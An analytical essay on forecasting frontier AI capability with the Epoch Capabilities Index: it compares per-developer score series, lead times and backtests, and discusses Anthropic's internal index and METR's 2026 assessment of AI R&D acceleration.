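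IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026, when the September line gives 168.2, with an interval from 164.6 to 174.3. By then Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method, so a new ECI score for this model or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 isn't directly comparable with that range. A fair comparison requires downloading the whole history under the new method, refitting the line to the records up to 9 June, and only then looking at the November scores. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but a gain on one benchmark can't be converted into a known number of ECI points.

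A ceiling on scores also complicates forecasts of a single benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. To forecast agents' scores, they chose a method that predicts Arena ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from those ratings. It predicted a top score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, but the top score on that benchmark's leaderboard in February 2026 was 79.2%.

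The forecasters had expected any error to be on the low side, because their forecast left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Faulty tests, which OpenAI found in about 16% of the problems, may explain part of the miss. A model that solved every problem correctly might still score only about 84%. An S-curve that levels off at 100% will overpredict scores near the top of such a benchmark, even if it has the pace of progress right.

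## Would one developer's models have shown the same trend?

Since late 2024, OpenAI's models alone would have shown almost the same trend as the combined series. Anthropic's models alone would have shown slower progress until autumn 2025 and faster progress after that. A company's data can be much richer than public data, but how well it serves as a guide to the whole frontier depends on the company and the period.

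### Splitting one table by developer

The check needs a single table of scores with a column for the developer. If M_D(t) is the highest score among developer D's models released by date t, the combined series is the highest of these values:

M(t) = max over all D of M_D(t)

All the series should come from the same download and follow the same counting rules. A forecaster can then compare their levels, delays, slopes and forecast errors. These are the values from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, with the average rise per year between the dates:

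| Series | 20 June 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Yearly rise to August 2025 | Yearly rise after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 130.00 | 150.00 | 162.48 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| OpenAI | 128.80 | 150.00 | 161.71 | 18.7 | 14.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 127.17 | 145.84 | 154.61 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Anthropic | 130.00 | 144.44 | 162.48 | 12.8 | 21.5 |

Anthropic's series starts and ends at the same scores as the combined series, because Anthropic held the record on both dates, so both rose by an average of 16.5 points a year over the full two years. In between, Anthropic fell 5.56 points behind and then caught up. Its best score rose by 18.04 points after August 2025, while the combined series rose by 12.48, and the 5.56-point difference closed the gap. A company's best score can't keep rising faster than the combined series by catching up, because once the company leads,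 the two series are the same.

Google's best score, by contrast, rose only 4.1 points between 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro held the record, and 13 August 2026, while the combined series rose 9.4. For almost six months of that time, Google's best score stayed at Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.61. All of Google's later entries in the table are Flash or Gemma models, its smaller lines, so the flat stretch may reflect which products Google chose to release as much as what it was able to build.

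### How far behind is each developer?

One way to measure a developer's delay is to count the time since the combined series first rose above that developer's best score. The delay is zero for the developer that holds the record. On 7 August 2025, Anthropic's best score was 144.44. The combined series had passed that level on 31 March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Anthropic was 129 days behind.

A delay measured on a single day can mislead, because it grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model. Anthropic was 164 days behind on 23 February 2025 and 69 days behind the next day, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average delay over every day from o1-mini's release on 12 September 2024 to Claude Fable 5's on 9 June 2026 was 112 days for Anthropic and 97 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI was behind on only 39 of those 635 days, so its average delay was less than one day and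 its series looks much like the combined one.

A forecaster interested in a particular capability level can instead compare when each developer first reached it:

| ECI level | First to reach it | OpenAI's delay | Google DeepMind's delay | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Anthropic, 20 June 2024 | 84 days | 96 days | – |
| 135 | OpenAI, 12 September 2024 | – | 90 days | 165 days |
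| 140 | OpenAI, 17 December 2024 | – | 104 days | 69 days |
| 145 | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | – | 50 days | 166 days |
| 150 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | – | 103 days | 182 days |
| 155 | OpenAI, 11 December 2025 | – | 245 days | 126 days |
| 160 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | – | Not reached by 1 September | 47 days |

Tiny differences in score can change an individual delay by more than two months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025. If it had scored 0.03 points higher, Anthropic's delay at 150 would have been 109 days instead of 182. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 155 by 0.02 points, which added 70 days to the delay at that level. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the typical delay over several levels is more informative than any single delay.

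Delays can also be measured against a fitted trend line, by dividing the developer's shortfall in points by the slope. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at about 165.2 and was rising by 14 points a year. The two methods give these delays:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind the combined series | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0 | 2.3 |
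| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.18 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.51 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Even the record holder was more than two months behind the line, because nobody had set a record for twelve weeks. The line separates developers with similar scores better than the combined series does. Moonshot, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have the same delay behind the combined series only because GPT-5.4 Pro passed all three of their scores in one step.

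OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set every record in the table from GPT-4 onwards, so a series limited to those three would have been identical over that period. However, DeepSeek-R1 came within three points of o1's record in January 2025, so forecasters who follow only American companies could miss a record.

### Changes of model and changes of company

The Decoder reported 17 changes of leading model since February 2024. The September table shows that in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model. The lead passed between companies in the other nine, so the total of 17 suggests a closer race than there was.

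The median time at the top also depends on whether models or companies are counted. For models it is 48 days in the September table, which agrees with the published figure of about seven weeks. For companies it is 78 days, or eleven weeks. OpenAI held the lead for 216 days with four models, from o3 in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro in November, its longest run since GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024. Google DeepMind's two runs lasted 16 and 23 days.

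The lead can also pass from one company to another without a new release. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place by one point, which ProPakistani described as Anthropic's first lead in over a year. In early July, the table published with Epoch AI's note on GPT-4's long lead put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, which returned the record to OpenAI. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.77 points.

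### A backtest with one line per developer

A backtest shows what these differences would have done to a forecast. Draw a straight line through each series' values on 20 June 2024 and 7 August 2025, which are 413 days apart, and extend it by 306 days to 9 June 2026:

forecast = M(Aug 2025) + (M(Aug 2025) − M(Jun 2024)) × 306 / 413

For the combined series this is 150 + 20 × 306 / 413, or 164.8. The actual record on 9 June was 162.5.

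| Line drawn through | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Error for the combined series | Error for the developer's own series |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 164.8 | 2.3 too high | – |
| OpenAI | 165.7 | 3.2 too high | 4.0 too high |
| Google DeepMind | 159.7 | 2.8 too low | 5.1 too high |
| Anthropic | 155.1 | 7.3 too low | 7.3 too low |

The combined line was the most accurate, followed closely by OpenAI's and Google's. Google's line came close partly by luck. It overestimated Google's own progress by five points, which offset most of the error from Google being behind the frontier.

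Anthropic's line would have been the most harmful to rely on, because it doesn't reach 160 until late October 2026, six months after GPT-5.5 Pro did. The combined line was wrong in the safer direction, reaching 160 at the start of March, about seven weeks before any model did. Anthropic held the record when the lines start in June 2024, so a forecaster who picked the leading company then and followed only that one would have made the worst forecast of the four.

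Two points per line are very few. The forecasts change considerably if the lines start on 12 September 2024, or if least squares fits each line to all the models that raised its series between the original two dates:

| Series | Original forecast | Start on 12 September 2024 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 164.8 | 162.4 | 165.1 |
| OpenAI | 165.7 | 162.4 | 166.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 159.7 | 163.2 | 167.6 |
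| Anthropic | 155.1 | 157.9 | 157.1 |

Google's forecast ranges from 2.8 points too low to 5.1 too high, so the backtest doesn't show whether its series is a good guide. Anthropic's is at least 4.6 points too low every time. The errors also depend on the end date. On 2 September 2026, the day before GPT-6 Astra's release, the record was still 162.5. On that day the original combined line was 6.5 points too high, and Google's was only 1.0 too high.

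The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. These models held the record on the two starting dates, so the combined line stays the same in every version of the index where they lead on those dates. Revisions to the index can still change the developers' other scores and the final result. With the July figures, the target would have been 161.3, and the combined line's error would have grown to 3.5 points. A forecaster working in August 2025 would have had yet another set of scores.

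The comparison also slightly favours the combined series, because that series contains the other three and is the one being predicted. It covers only one period, in which one company started far behind and finished in front. A fair test of the general method would repeat the comparison from many starting dates, using only the scores available on each date.

### Did the companies speed up at different times?

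In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the frontier accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI did. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace with reasoning models, overtook the other developers and from then on largely determined the combined trend. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled in late 2025, which eventually put it in the lead.

The September table supports the first half of this account. OpenAI's series rose by only 2.9 points in the 18 months after GPT-4. It then jumped by 7.6 points on the day o1-mini came out and gained another 25 points in the next 19 months. Anthropic's series had no such change in September 2024. It jumped by 7.5 points in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model, and then gained only 2.6 points by August.

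Anthropic's later speed-up is less clear in these data. A line fitted to the models that raised its series from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises by 13.2 points a year. A line from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 rises by 18.9 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. Without Claude Fable 5, the second line rises 1.2 times as fast as the first. The blogger wrote two months after the September table, so later models may have made the change clearer.

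If nostalgebraist is right, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the combined frontier doubled its pace only once. A forecaster who doubled the current frontier trend because of Anthropic's recent growth would then count the same kind of improvement twice. But the argument doesn't rule out a second acceleration of the frontier. If Anthropic stays in front and keeps its faster pace, the combined series will grow at that pace too.

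### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI and reported it in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that material on Hugo Bowne's website, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models. Its values aren't directly comparable with the public ECI values.

Anthropic used the index to test whether its progress was accelerating. It split its series at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed. The result depended heavily on where the split was:

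| Split at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in all three rows. The later slope more than doubles in the last row because only two months separate Claude Opus 4.6's release from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, and one large jump over so short a time produces a very steep line. Claude Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The ratios near 2 are therefore more believable than 4.28, although they also depend on Claude Mythos Preview.

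*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two reasons why the jump might overstate lasting progress. Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for those Epoch AI uses. Claude Mythos Preview may also belong to a new, larger class of model, as leaked information suggested, in which case growth could slow again once the gain from the extra size is used up. Anthropic credited the acceleration to advances by its human researchers, not to AI doing the research.

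### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question again with more data. For 11 weeks, METR staff had access to internal scores, computing figures and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

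METR found that Anthropic's scores on its internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that an earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

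The most useful result for a forecaster is that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore not evidence of a doubling at the frontier. The contrast is even larger in the public table, where Anthropic's yearly rise after August 2025 was 1.7 times its earlier rate, while the combined series' was only 0.8 times its earlier rate. Those ratios use two points per period and stop in June, so they can't replace METR's estimates.

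The baseline accounts for some of the difference. In a list of limitations that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a later return to the normal pace look like an acceleration. METR also warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

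Commentators also disagree about the shape of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with only public models, with only Opus models and without trend lines. The user concluded that the data fit a large jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would be a smaller lasting acceleration than 1.9. thezvi argues that a single jump could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. Both writers think growth was faster after the jump, and a few more months of scores should show by how much.

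METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance (tentatively about 80%, according to Lorica), though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This conflicts with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

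### What each kind of series can show

A company can test its models before anyone outside has access to them, and can run them all on the same tasks with the same settings. Its series therefore has fewer gaps and shows capabilities earlier, though how much earlier depends on the model. On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and dprkay puts the score differences at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. An internal model with no public counterpart could be much further ahead.

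A series that mixes internal and released models needs consistent dates. Suppose a company dates released models by launch and internal ones by the end of training, and normally launches a model two months after training ends. At 29 points a year, the internal models would appear 4.8 points further ahead than they should, making the end of the trend too steep. Using the end of training for every model avoids this.

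Some questions about one company need a series built only from its models. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A combined series can't show whether it has, because another company's release could raise the series without any change at Anthropic. The baseline also matters, since an unusually slow early period would make the threshold easier to reach.

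A public series covers every company whose models people can test, and outsiders can recalculate it from the scores. It would have shown OpenAI's lead in 2025, which Anthropic's series could not. METR also publishes evidence of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from its tests of public models. The post's full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

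Adding Anthropic's internal models to the public series would skew comparisons between developers unless the other companies provided comparable scores for their own unreleased models. Anthropic's records would move to earlier dates while the other companies' records stayed at their release dates. A forecaster who has internal scores from only one company should plot them as a separate line and compare developers using only their public models.
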